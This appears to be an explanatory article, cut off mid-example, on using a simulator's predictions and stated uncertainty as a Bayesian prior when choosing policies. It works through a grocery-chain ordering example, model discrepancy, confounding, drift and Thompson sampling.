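# Using a simulator's stated uncertainty as a prior when choosing policies for the real world

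## From a simulator's output to a prior belief

A simulator is a model that predicts what would happen in a real system under a given policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Climate scientists, cardiologists, robot engineers and retailers all use simulators, often because experiments on the real system are slow or expensive. A planner who has a simulator and only a few real trials can combine the two with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. The simulator's predictions supply the prior, which is what the planner believes before seeing any real data, and the posterior is what the planner believes afterwards. Many simulators also report a spread around their predictions, and this stated uncertainty determines how firmly the planner holds the prior and how much real data it takes to change it.

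A good simulator used as a prior can replace much of an expensive experiment. But a simulator can be wrong in ways that its stated uncertainty does not measure, and the planner then starts with a confident but wrong prior.

### Two ordering policies

*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a grocery chain deciding how much fresh food to order for its stores. The chain fits a demand model to the stores' past sales and uses the fitted model to compute each store's orders. The chain's simulator is this demand model with some accounting for stock and waste added.

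Newer demand simulators use large language models. In *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026), such a model generates the purchases of a virtual population of shoppers, and the seller sets the price that does best with them. A retailer would want a simulator because sales records do not show what demand would have been at other prices. For the same reason, even the "true" demand in the paper's pricing experiment had to come from a fitted model.

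Suppose the grocery chain has narrowed its choice to two policies. Policy A fills the shelf to a high level every Monday, and higher still before a holiday. Policy B follows the same calendar with smaller quantities, so it wastes less but runs out more often. In the simulator, A earns an average of $5,000 per store per week and B earns $4,400. The simulator gives each figure a standard deviation of $200.

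That 2 comes from fitting the demand parameters to past sales, which do not determine them exactly. The chain therefore draws many plausible parameter values, runs the simulator at each, and measures the spread of the resulting average profits. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Treven, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) does the same with a pendulum. It draws the pendulum's mass, length and other constants from a plausible range and solves the equation of motion for each draw, which gives a distribution of predictions.

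For the chain, a real trial is one store following one policy for one week. Weather, roadworks or a competitor's sale can shift a single store's weekly profit, and these results scatter around the policy's true average with a standard deviation of 20. The 2 describes the chain's uncertainty about A's true average, which real trials can reduce, whereas the 20 would remain even if the chain knew that average perfectly.

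### The normal update and the prior weight

The simplest way to turn the output into a prior is to copy it. The chain's prior for A's true average is then a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 50 and standard deviation 2, and its prior for B's is a normal distribution with mean 44 and the same standard deviation. Parikh and colleagues instead use a separate normal prior for the average reward of each action in each situation, centred on the simulator's value.

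Updating a normal belief takes only arithmetic. Define the precision of a belief as one divided by its variance. In the standard rule, which the textbook chapter *Normal-Normal Model* sets out, precisions add:

posterior precision = 1 / prior variance + n / noise variance

Here n is the number of real trials. The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the trial average, with each weighted by its precision. For policy A the prior has a precision of 1/4, or 0.25, while one store-week has a precision of 1/400, or 0.0025. The prior therefore counts for as much as 100 store-weeks. This number is the prior weight:

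n₀ = noise variance / prior variance = 20² / 2² = 100

With it, the update becomes easy to read:

posterior mean = (n₀ × prior mean + n × trial average) / (n₀ + n)

Medical statisticians call the prior weight the effective sample size. In *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019) give the same result in reverse: a normal prior whose variance is the noise variance divided by n₀ is worth n₀ observations. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that companies report how much a prior influences a trial's analysis, for instance as an equivalent number of patients, according to Xtalks' *FDA Draft Guidance Sets Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*.

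The prior weight is inversely proportional to the square of the stated standard deviation, so modest changes in it have large effects. If the simulator had reported a standard deviation of 10 instead of 2, the prior weight would be 400/100 = 4. The table compares the two cases. The values in its second and third rows hold if the errors in the two predictions are independent, and its last row shows the result if the chain runs A for 25 store-weeks and earns an average of 46.

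| | Stated standard deviation 2 | Stated standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight n₀ | 100 | 4 |
| Probability, before any trial, that A is better than B | 98% | 66% |
| Expected loss from adopting A without a trial | 0.02 | 3.1 |
| Belief about A after the 25 store-weeks (mean, standard deviation) | 49.2, 1.8 | 46.6, 3.7 |

The expected loss is the amount by which B might turn out better, averaged over everything the prior allows. In the left column it is about $2 per store per week, so hardly any experiment would be worth running to avoid it. In the right column it is over $300. The two columns have the same predictions, 50 and 44, and the same real data, and differ only in the stated standard deviation.

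### Beliefs about what happens next

One average per policy is too coarse when today's order changes tomorrow's situation, as it does if unsold stock carries over. The planner then also needs beliefs about transitions, the probabilities of moving from one situation to another after a given action. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) explains that its parameters act as counts of how many times the planner has supposedly already seen each outcome. The planner updates its beliefs by adding the real counts to these prior counts, and *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) writes out this update for every pair of situation and action.

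Suppose the simulator predicts that after a large order the shelf ends the week empty with probability 0.7, half full with probability 0.2 and full with probability 0.1. The planner must also choose or accept a concentration, which is the total of the prior counts. With a concentration of 50, the prior counts are 35, 10 and 5. Over the next ten real weeks, the shelf ends up empty four times, half full four times and full twice. The counts become 39, 14 and 7, and the probability of an empty shelf falls from 0.70 to 0.65. With a concentration of 5, the same ten weeks would lower it to 0.50. The concentration plays the same role for transitions as n₀ does for average profit.

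Another option is to place the prior on the simulator's parameters instead of its outputs. In *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026), an online retailer starts with a prior over a grid of possible demand parameters, ranging from weak to strong markets, and updates it after each selling season. Since every policy's predicted profit depends on the same parameters, evidence about one policy shifts beliefs about the others. With separate priors for policies A and B, a trial of A doesn't change the belief about B.

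### The argument for the practice

The reasoning behind all this is short enough to set out in full:

1. The simulator holds real knowledge about the system.
2. Its stated variance measures how far its predictions may lie from the truth.
3. A coherent reasoner uses all the knowledge available.
4. So the planner should take the simulator's predictions, with their stated variances, as the prior.

There is good evidence that even crude simulators encode knowledge. Treven and colleagues give the example of a textbook "bicycle model" of a car's steering, which leaves out tyre sliding but still captures how throttle, speed and steering relate. A learner without the model would have to work that out from data. On a small, fast radio-controlled car, their method used a simple simulator as the prior and learned a parking manoeuvre that involves drifting, with substantially less data than rival methods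 needed.

Philosophers have long appealed to coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the Bayesian view that a rational person who learns something new must conditionalize, which means adopting the probabilities that their initial beliefs already assigned given that evidence. In *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models*, Wilkinson and Lanyon (2023) also recommend Bayesian methods as a coherent way to combine different sources of information. They consider the need to specify a prior the biggest drawback, because the posterior is often sensitive to it, but also a strength, because it lets experts build their knowledge into the analysis.

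However, coherence does not favour a standard deviation of 2 over one of 10, because a planner can update correctly from either. "All the knowledge available" also includes what the planner knows about how often similar simulators are wrong, which may justify a prior much wider than the stated one. The conclusion that the planner should copy the stated variance therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that this variance measures the simulator's real error.

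### What the planner gains if the premises hold

If the 2 is accurate, the simulator saves the grocery chain a lot of data collection. Learning A's average that precisely from real data alone would take 100 store-weeks, and B's would take another 100. Online businesses face the same problem on a larger scale. A conventional A/B test, which shows different versions of a product to different groups of users, can require hundreds of thousands or millions of interactions, according to *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026).

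In medicine, prior information has taken the place of some trial subjects, although it came from earlier patients and not from a simulator. Neuenschwander and colleagues describe a trial of the drug secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, a chronic inflammatory disease. The investigators built a prior from eight earlier trials that showed how patients respond to a placebo, and gave the placebo to only 6 patients and the drug to 24. This cut the cost and length of the trial and made recruitment easier.

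The best-known early demonstration with a simulator used a six-legged robot. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) simulated millions of ways of walking and stored the roughly 13,000 best and most varied gaits with their predicted speeds. They then damaged the real robot, in one case by removing a leg. Its software picked a promising gait, tried it, revised the predictions for that gait and similar ones, and repeated the cycle until a gait reached 90 percent of the highest speed in the revised predictions. Across four kinds of damage, this took a median of eight physical trials, or about a minute. In *Efficient reinforcement learning for robots using informative simulated priors*, Cutler and How (2015) also found that a simulated prior sped up learning and improved performance, in simulation and on hardware.

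Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026), in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, measured the benefit of a prior taken from a simulator in terms of regret, the value lost compared with the best available policy. They tested it on chemotherapy dosing, where the learner chose among eight dose levels and succeeded if a patient's exposure to the drug stayed within a therapeutic window. The prior came from a simple model of how the body clears the drug, while the simulated patients followed a more complicated one. Starting from the prior cut cumulative regret by a factor of 1.79 compared with standard dosing by body surface area, and by 1.85 compared with a learner that had no prior information. No real patients took part, so these figures show how much a fairly good model can reduce regret when the truth is another, more complicated model. The paper also derives a lower bound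 on the regret caused by a prior that is confident and wrong.

An error that raises every option's predicted value by the same amount does not affect the choice between them. If the chain's simulator overstates profit by $1,000 a week under both A and B, the chain still picks the right policy. The planner therefore needs an accurate measure of the error in the predicted difference between policies.

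### Where the risk lies

The premise about the stated variance is much harder to defend than the other two. Wilkinson and Lanyon describe misspecification, in which no setting of a simulator's parameters reproduces the real system, as the most common situation in calibration. The simulator may leave out part of the mechanism, or the world may have changed since it was fitted. The error can be large. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) reports that, in an archive of headline experiments from the website Upworthy, raw language-model outputs recovered only 39 percent of the effect measured on human readers. Calibrating the outputs against human outcomes closed the gap, but that requires real data.

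The successes in robotics are weaker evidence for this premise than they first appear, because the researchers mostly did not rely on the simulator's own spread. Cully and colleagues deliberately assigned low confidence to every predicted speed because nobody had tried the gaits in reality. This caution was warranted, since their simulator modelled an intact robot and the real one was missing parts. Cutler and How used the mean of their simulated prior. Treven and colleagues added a separate term for the gap between simulator and reality, then tested the method without it. The spread from the parameter draws did just as well alone on three of four simulated systems, but not on the pendulum, because the parameters could not express friction and air resistance. So the stated spread is sometimes enough, but a planner may not know in advance when it is. *Bayesian Optimization with Automatic Prior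 Selection for Data-Efficient Direct Policy Search* (2017) raises a similar objection to earlier work with simulated priors, all of which assumed that the designer knew the right prior beforehand.

Medical researchers tend to discount the prior weight from the start. Neuenschwander and colleagues insist that a prior built from past trials must count for fewer patients than those trials enrolled, since trials differ in ways nobody fully knows. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes a stricter scheme for simulated patients, developed for a study of fractures in the leads of heart devices. In this scheme, n₀ depends on how closely the simulated results match those of a real trial running alongside. It falls to zero if the results disagree badly enough, and it cannot exceed a maximum the researchers set in advance.

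## What the stated variance measures and what it leaves out

The $200 standard deviation around policy A's predicted $5,000 a week measures how much the prediction varies across the grocery chain's draws of the demand parameters. Every draw used the same equations and came from a fit to the same sales records. If the equations are wrong or the records are misleading, all the draws share the resulting error, and the standard deviation doesn't reflect it.

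### Six sources of error

Some of the error is Monte Carlo error, which arises because a simulator with random demand gives a slightly different average each time the chain runs it. If simulated store-weeks have a standard deviation of $2,000, the average of 10,000 of them has a standard error of $20, and the planner can make it as small as they like by adding runs. Suppose the planner mistakes that $20 for the prior standard deviation. If real store-weeks vary as much as simulated ones, the prior then gets a weight of 10,000 store-weeks, because the mistake counts every simulated week as a real one.

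The $2,000 scatter of single real weeks is outcome randomness, so it belongs in the noise variance. Copying it into the prior variance gives the whole simulator only as much weight as one week of data from one real store.

The $200 measures parameter uncertainty. It shrinks as the sales history grows, and it covers only the worlds that the demand model can describe. The discrepancy is the error that remains at the best parameter setting. For example, the model might have no term for shoppers who find an empty shelf and never come back, and no parameter value can supply one. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, divides a simulation's total error into structural, parametric and numerical parts, with the numerical part coming from approximations such as a coarse time step. Smyl warns that data cannot always separate these parts, so a wrong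 parameter can partly hide a missing mechanism.

Confounding arises when the people who chose the past actions knew something that the records omit. In a vending-machine simulation by Parikh and colleagues, the past operator stocked the machines according to local demand, which the operator could see but the records did not include. Suppose that policy A's large orders earn $5,200 in a busy week and $3,200 in a quiet one, and that half of all weeks are busy, so the true average is $4,200. If store managers could see busy weeks coming and placed 90 percent of their large orders in them, the records would show an average of $5,000. More records of the same kind would make the chain more confident in the $5,000 figure, even though policy B, at $4,400, would be the better choice.

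Drift can produce the same error. Suppose managers had ordered without any foresight, but 90 percent of weeks were busy when the chain collected its data and only half are busy now. The simulator's $5,000 was correct at the time, but the average has since fallen to $4,200. In both cases the prediction is wrong by four stated standard deviations.

| Source of error | What reduces it | Does the reported variance usually include it? |
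|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo error | More simulator runs | Often, as a standard error |
| Outcome randomness | Nothing, for a single week | Sometimes, as the spread of simulated outcomes |
| Parameter uncertainty | More data for fitting | Yes, if the planner samples the parameters |
| Discrepancy | A better model, or direct trials of the policy | Rarely |
| Confounding | Trials that assign actions at random | Rarely |
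| Drift | Recent data | Rarely |

Sargsyan, Huan and Najm (2019) write in *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* that methods for measurement noise and parameter uncertainty are fairly mature, but that standard calibration methods typically assume the model itself is correct. They add that the model's own error is often the largest part of the total uncertainty in complex physical systems.

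### How model errors add up in a policy's value

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, turns errors in a model into a limit on the error in a policy's value. Let ε_r be the largest error in the predicted reward of one step. Let ε_p be the largest error in the transition probabilities, measured as the biggest difference in the probability that simulator and reality give to any set of next states. If each step's reward lies between zero and R_max, then over T steps:

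|real value − simulated value| ≤ T × ε_r + R_max × ε_p × T(T − 1)/2

A reward error can recur at every step, which gives the first term. A transition error can put the simulated store in the wrong state and so affect its earnings in every remaining step. Adding up the remaining steps, from T − 1 down to zero, gives T(T − 1)/2.

Suppose weekly profit lies between zero and $8,000, ε_r is $300 and ε_p is 0.01. Over four weeks, the reward term is $1,200 and the transition term is $480. Over a year, the reward term is $15,600 and the transition term is about $106,000. These are worst cases, but they show why a simulator that is good enough to choose next week's order may not be good enough to compare policies over a year.

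The May 2026 version of the paper by Parikh and colleagues extends the lemma by tracing the error through a chain of four models. The first is the real system, where a hidden variable such as local demand affects results. The second is the average behaviour of that system as it appears in the states the planner records. The third is the calibration limit, the model that the fitting procedure would approach with unlimited historical data, and the fourth is the simulator. The step from the first model to the second can add error because the recorded states leave out some of the past, although the paper treats this error as negligible on the assumption that the effect of the hidden variable's past values soon fades. The next step can add error because the historical data are confounded. The paper calls the gap between the calibration limit and the simulator the misspecification residual.

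In the vending-machine simulation, the simulator captured only 39 to 47 percent of true demand at two of five machines. The policy that was optimal in the simulator earned 89 percent of what an operator who could see the hidden demand would have earned over 100 days, and 38 percent over 1,600 days.

The stated variance does not appear in the lemma. The May version likewise says that the prior's stated parameters bound the posterior uncertainty but do not estimate the simulator's error. This is because the posterior standard deviation in the normal update is the noise standard deviation divided by the square root of n₀ + n, which depends on the number of trials but not on their results. After 25 store-weeks of policy A, the chain will report a standard deviation of $179 whether those weeks averaged $4,600 or $1,000.

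#### Can real data reduce the residual?

The May version also claims that real interaction cannot reduce the misspecification residual. This is true by the paper's definition, because the residual compares the simulator with the calibration limit, and new data change neither. But the planner does not have to keep using the simulator's number.

In the confounded example, the simulator overstates A's profit by $800. If the chain tries A for n store-weeks, the simulator's weight in the updated estimate is 100/(100 + n). On average, $400 of the error remains after 100 store-weeks and $80 after 900. The chain could instead estimate A's profit only from a pilot, a limited experiment that assigns orders at random. That estimate would not contain the simulator's $800 error, but after 100 store-weeks it would have a sampling error with a standard deviation of $200.

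So the claim does not apply to the planner's beliefs about state-action pairs that the pilot covers. The paper's own results support this, since the policy earned 71 percent of the ideal over 1,600 days when the operator kept updating the predictions from the machines' sales, and 38 percent without updating. Another version of the paper explicitly separates the simulator's tables, which stay fixed as the centre of the prior, from a working model that changes with the data.

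The claim holds for pairs that no trial covers, if the planner updates each pair only from its own data. It also holds if the planner uses the pilot only to retune the simulator's parameters, because no parameter setting reproduces reality. Even a direct estimate describes only the conditions during the pilot. If the share of busy weeks changes later, the estimate becomes outdated, as the simulator did.

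### Adding the discrepancy to the model

In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed putting the missing error into the equation. In their framework, which Smyl calls perhaps the most widely cited explicit treatment of model error, a real measurement z at input x has three parts:

z = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here θ stands for the simulator's parameters, δ(x) is the discrepancy and ε is measurement noise. Because δ is an unknown function of the input, it needs its own prior. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that typically gives δ similar values at nearby inputs.

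*Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, 2014) gives a small example of what happens without δ. The simulator describes a simple machine whose output is θ times the effort put in, so θ is the machine's efficiency. The real machine also loses work to friction, and the loss grows with effort.

To see the effect in numbers, suppose that the true efficiency is 0.65 and that friction reduces the output at effort x to 0.65x/(1 + x/20). An engineer measures the output equally often at efforts 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a noise standard deviation of 0.3, and fits the straight line. The least-squares slope is the sum of x times output, divided by the sum of x squared. Without noise that is 16.74/30, or 0.558. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.3 divided by the square root of the sum of x squared over all measurements. Starting from a flat prior, the engineer would on average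 report:

| Number of measurements | Estimate of θ | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.558 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.558 | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.558 | 0.556 to 0.560 |

The interval still contains the true value of 0.65 after four measurements but excludes it after 100, and every further measurement makes the engineer more confident in the wrong value. The calculation correctly finds the slope that best fits the data, but that slope differs from the machine's efficiency because it includes some of the effect of friction.

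The line's error is small where the engineer took measurements. At effort 2, for example, it predicts 1.12 and the machine delivers 1.18. The error is larger outside the measured range, and at effort 10 the line predicts 5.58 while the machine delivers 4.33. A planner who uses a simulator to judge untried policies is often predicting outside the measured range too.

Sargsyan and colleagues show the same pattern by fitting an exponential growth model to data from a process that levels off. As the data accumulate, the uncertainty bands around the predictions shrink until they no longer cover the gap between the model and the data.

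Adding the discrepancy term δ changes the result, but the data cannot fully separate δ from the efficiency θ. An efficiency of 0.65 with a growing loss fits the measurements as well as an efficiency of 0.558 with a small, uneven discrepancy. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found that a Gaussian-process discrepancy corrected the predictions within the range of the data, but they recovered the true efficiency only when the prior for δ included realistic knowledge about how the loss behaves.

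Sargsyan and colleagues point out two further limits. Each measurement gives only the sum of discrepancy and noise, so separating them takes extra assumptions or repeated measurements at the same input. Also, a discrepancy fitted to one output does not correct the others, so if the chain learns δ for profit, it still does not know the error in predicted waste. They prefer to build the correction into the model by making some of its parameters random, so that the extra uncertainty affects every output.

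### Betting with a nearly correct model

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that a tiny error in a model can be enough to make its probabilities dangerous. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a demon who knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the world, and their thought experiment gives this demon two apprentices. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equations but can only measure the present state roughly. The Freshman has the same rough measurements and a slightly wrong equation.

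Two apprentices, the Freshman and the Senior, have to predict the number of fish in a pond, as a fraction r of the most it can hold. The Freshman's equation predicts that next week's fraction will be 4r(1 − r). The Senior uses the true equation, which contains a small extra term. Starting from the same fraction, their predictions for the following week never differ by more than 0.005. To represent their uncertainty, both apprentices run their equations forward from the same 1,024 plausible starting values. Their forecasts overlap fairly well after two and four weeks, but after eight weeks they barely overlap, and the Freshman is confident of outcomes that do not happen. In a repeat of the test from 2,048 random starting points, the Freshman's eight-week forecast agreed with the Senior's in only about a quarter of cases.

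The cause is the pond's chaotic dynamics. Under this equation, small differences double each week on average, so an error of 0.005 can grow to 0.64 in seven doublings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast allows for errors in measuring the fish through its starting values, but not for an error in the equation.

The Freshman then opens a casino that takes bets on the fish population four weeks ahead, when the forecasts still look good. The odds are the reciprocals of the Freshman's probabilities, so an outcome with a quoted probability of 0.01 pays £100 for a £1 stake. If its real probability is 0.10, that £1 returns £10 on average. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each, and each stakes a tenth of their wealth on outcomes within one band of quoted probability. They have no information that the Freshman lacks. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them have at least ten times their starting money. In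 another 2,048 runs, the casino starts with £1 million and goes bankrupt within 40 rounds every time.

Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who bases decisions on a nonlinear model's probabilities should first show that small errors in the model's structure do not matter. They call the danger from such errors the hawkmoth effect, after the butterfly effect, in which small errors in the starting state grow.

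This conclusion drew several replies. In *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, Goodwin and Winsberg treat the case as an argument by analogy and question how far the analogy extends. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) examine the theorems about structural stability to which Frigg and colleagues had appealed. Structural stability roughly means that a small change to a system's equations leaves the overall pattern of its behaviour intact. Nabergall and colleagues answer that a system can lack this property even if only one system with slightly different equations behaves differently, and that the definition does not quantify the resulting error. They note that astronomers predict the solar system very well even though it lacks structural stability.

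They also object to the pond example. They prove that a modeller can add any bounded function to an equation and, by scaling that function down far enough, keep the one-step error below any chosen limit. The fish equation is therefore one hand-picked case among infinitely many similar equations, and its behaviour is weak evidence about typical modelling errors. They report that climate modellers find that most small changes in a model's structure do not change the results much, but they accept that some do. For example, seven to ten days ahead, the European forecasting centre's model predicted Hurricane Sandy's landfall in New York, while the American model predicted that the storm would head out to sea. They conclude that modellers have to look at the evidence case by case.

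Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail. They restate the claim as a conditional: if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits its ability to produce probabilities fit for decisions.

The critics have the better case on how common the problem is, because neither the theorems nor one equation for fish can establish that. Their complaint about the one-step error is less useful to a planner. Most planners would test a simulator by checking next week's predictions against next week's results, and the Freshman's model would easily pass that test. Whether a model that passes also predicts well over longer periods depends on whether its errors grow or fade. In the pond, each week's error feeds into the next, whereas a grocery chain that throws out unsold food every Sunday starts each week afresh, so an error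 in one week's stock doesn't carry over.

### Right effects and wrong spreads

When language models stand in for shoppers or managers, the spread of their answers can be wrong even if the main effect is right. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave 11 language models the instructions from nine published experiments on how people manage stock, bid in auctions, join queues and make forecasts. A large project had recently repeated these experiments with people at several sites, which provided human data for comparison.

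The researchers first tested whether the simulated answers showed the original effect, in the right direction and with a p-value below 0.01. Larger models did well. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 reproduced seven of the nine experiments, while the 7-billion version failed on six. The researchers then compared the full distributions of answers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to become the other. They used the distance between groups of human participants as the benchmark. Even strong models often fell short, and an important reason was that the spread of their answers didn't match the spread of the human answers.

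The size of an effect could also be wrong when its direction was right. In one experiment, participants forecast demand, and the researchers measured how strongly they reacted to the latest error. The ideal reaction was 0 in a stable market and 0.94 in an unstable one. People overreacted in the stable market, at 0.59, and slightly underreacted in the unstable one, at 0.89. GPT-4 overreacted less than people did in the stable market, at 0.16, and underreacted much more in the unstable one, at 0.33.

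If the simulator's spread is wrong, the chain will order the wrong amount. Suppose weekly demand for a salad averages 100 boxes with a standard deviation of 20. To have enough stock in 90 percent of weeks, the chain needs about 126 boxes. If it relied on a simulator with the right average but a standard deviation of 10, it would stock 113 and run out in 26 percent of weeks instead of 10. A wrong spread also distorts the prior weight, n₀, which would be a quarter of its correct value if the chain took its noise variance from simulated shoppers who vary half as much as real ones.

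The models in the test are old, and the researchers left reasoning modes off, so current models may not make errors of the same size. The study also found that the spread of answers depends on settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. Tuning these settings often brought the answers closer to the human distribution. Asking the model to reason step by step helped in some experiments and hurt in others. Because an operator can widen the spread by changing a setting, it is weak evidence of how much real people vary until someone has compared it with human data.

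### Would an honest variance include the discrepancy?

A Bayesian could object that these criticisms apply only to careless priors. The prior is supposed to express everything the planner believes, including doubts about the simulator. A planner who states those doubts honestly will report a variance that covers discrepancy, confounding and drift.

This is right in principle. If the planner thinks such errors could put A's profit off by about $1,000, they can add the corresponding variance to the stated variance, which cuts the prior weight to about 4 store-weeks. But the $1,000 comes from the planner's judgement, not from the simulator's output.

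The judgement is also difficult and subtle, according to mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of model discrepancy, a guide for people who build statistical approximations of simulators. The guide adds that the discrepancy term has no "true" value, because it is a simple stand-in for a very complicated difference. Planners can learn something by altering the simulator's assumptions and seeing how its predictions change, but this misses mechanisms that nobody has thought of. Frigg and colleagues argue that averaging over all possible models faces a deeper difficulty, because nobody has defined that set and, even if someone did, there would be no obvious way to assign probabilities to its members.

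A wider variance may not be enough, because some errors have a likely direction. If managers placed large orders when they expected busy weeks, the records probably overstate what large orders earn. The prior for A should then have a lower mean as well as a wider spread.

The planner must also judge how strongly the errors in different predictions are correlated. Suppose the discrepancy has a standard deviation of $1,000 for both A and B, on top of the independent $200 that the simulator reports for each. If the two discrepancies have a correlation of 0.9, most of the error cancels in the comparison, and the probability that A is better is 87 percent, compared with 66 percent if they are independent.

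## How an overconfident prior slows learning from real data

Suppose the grocery chain uses the simulator's stated variance in its prior and adopts policy A, which the simulator has overrated. A actually earns $4,000 per store per week, while B would earn $4,400, as the simulator predicts. The mistake is relatively easy to correct here because the chain is using the overrated policy and collects evidence against it every week.

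### How long the chain takes to switch

The chain uses whichever policy has the higher posterior mean. It collects no data on B, so its estimate for B stays at $4,400, and it switches once its estimate for A falls below that. If A's results average their true value, the estimate for A after n store-weeks, in hundreds of dollars, is:

(n₀ × 50 + n × 40) / (n₀ + n)

This equals 44 when 6 × n₀ = 4 × n, so the number of store-weeks before the switch is:

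n = n₀ × (50 − 44) / (44 − 40) = 1.5 × n₀

The numerator is A's predicted lead over B, and the denominator is how far A actually falls short of B. The table shows the results for the stated standard deviation of $200 and for a larger one of $1,000.

| | Standard deviation $200 | Standard deviation $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight n₀ | 100 | 4 |
| Store-weeks before A's estimate falls to B's | 150 | 6 |
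| Profit lost by then | $60,000 | $2,400 |
| Store-weeks before the 95 percent interval for A includes $4,000 | 551 | 0 |

The lost profit is the number of store-weeks before the switch times the weekly shortfall, which equals n₀ times A's predicted lead. It therefore doesn't depend on how far A falls short of B. If the shortfall were only $100 a week, the chain would take 600 store-weeks to switch, but it would still lose $60,000.

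These figures assume average luck. With the narrow prior, the chance that A's estimate lies below B's is 16 percent after 100 store-weeks, 50 percent after 150 and 90 percent after 250. When the estimates cross, the chain still puts A's average at $4,400 with a standard deviation of $126, which is more than three standard deviations from the true value.

A wide prior can also lead to the wrong choice. If the simulator were right and A really earned $5,000, a chain with a prior weight of 4 would have roughly a one-in-three chance of abandoning the better policy at some point because a few bad weeks pushed A's estimate below B's. With a prior weight of 100, this would almost never happen.

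### Do the data swamp the prior?

The prior's share of the posterior mean is n₀/(n₀ + n), which shrinks towards zero as trials accumulate, so the data eventually outweigh any prior. People often conclude that an overconfident prior doesn't matter in the long run, but this helps the chain only if there are enough trials, they measure what the decision depends on, and the prior gives the true value a realistic probability.

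Whether 150 store-weeks is a lot depends on the size of the chain. Fifty stores could produce them in three weeks, although a storm or holiday that affected every store at once would make the results less informative. A single store would need almost three years, and demand might have changed by then. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a news website that can make only a few recommendations before a new user leaves. The researchers explain that it is enough for the prior to give the truth a tiny probability, informally called a "grain of truth", when the horizon is very long, but this is of little use when the horizon is short.

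The data must also be about the right quantity. A's weekly profits are evidence about what A earns in current conditions, but not about later costs, such as suppliers raising their prices next year in response to the larger orders. If the chain has a separate prior for each policy, it also learns nothing from those profits about a policy it has never tried.

A normal prior never excludes any value completely, but with a standard deviation of $200, the prior density at $4,000 is about 270,000 times lower than at $5,000. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 12.5, and each store-week of A shifts the log-odds between the two values by 0.125 on average. The chain therefore needs 100 store-weeks just to make $4,000 as plausible as $5,000. With a standard deviation of $1,000, the log-ratio is only 0.5, and four store-weeks are enough. These store-week counts equal the two prior weights.

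If a prior gives the true value zero probability, no amount of data can correct it. Suppose the chain saves 100 of the simulator's draws for A's average profit and treats them as the only possible values. The lowest of the 100 would typically be about $4,500. If real results came in around $4,000, the chain would end up putting all its belief on that lowest draw, and A would still look better than B, which earns $4,400. The chain would use A forever, and more data would only make it more certain that A earns $4,500.

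### Thompson sampling

So far the chain has always used the policy with the higher estimate. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, adds some experimentation. In each round, the planner draws one possible value for each policy from the posterior and uses the policy with the highest draw. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) describes the method's defining property, which is that the planner chooses each option with a probability equal to the posterior probability that it is best.

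The amount of experimentation therefore depends on the stated uncertainty. With standard deviations of $200 for both policies, the chain would initially use B in about one week out of 60, compared with about one week out of three with standard deviations of $1,000. Under the $200 prior, the chance of choosing B would rise as bad results for A came in, reaching 15 percent after 50 store-weeks of A and 34 percent after 100, if B's estimate stayed at $4,400.

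Rarely trying options that have a low prior probability of being the best is efficient when the prior is right. Cai and colleagues point out that if this probability is below 1/T, a planner with a correct prior will on average try the option less than once in T rounds. This helps a news site with thousands of new articles, which can't test them all. Once no plausible draw would make an option the best, the method has in effect ruled it out, as Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) note in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*. If the prior is wrong, the planner may rule out the best option.

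#### When every candidate model is wrong

Thompson sampling can also fail with unlimited data if the planner chooses among a fixed set of models and none of them is true. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies what happens with two models and two actions, and illustrates this with a firm that has two demand models, one favouring a high price and the other a low price.

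The same thing could happen to the grocery chain. Suppose it has two models of its stores:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 predicts | $5,000 | $4,400 |
| Model 2 predicts | $4,200 | $4,800 |
| Truth in the first case | $4,300 | $4,500 |
| Truth in the second case | $4,700 | $4,900 |

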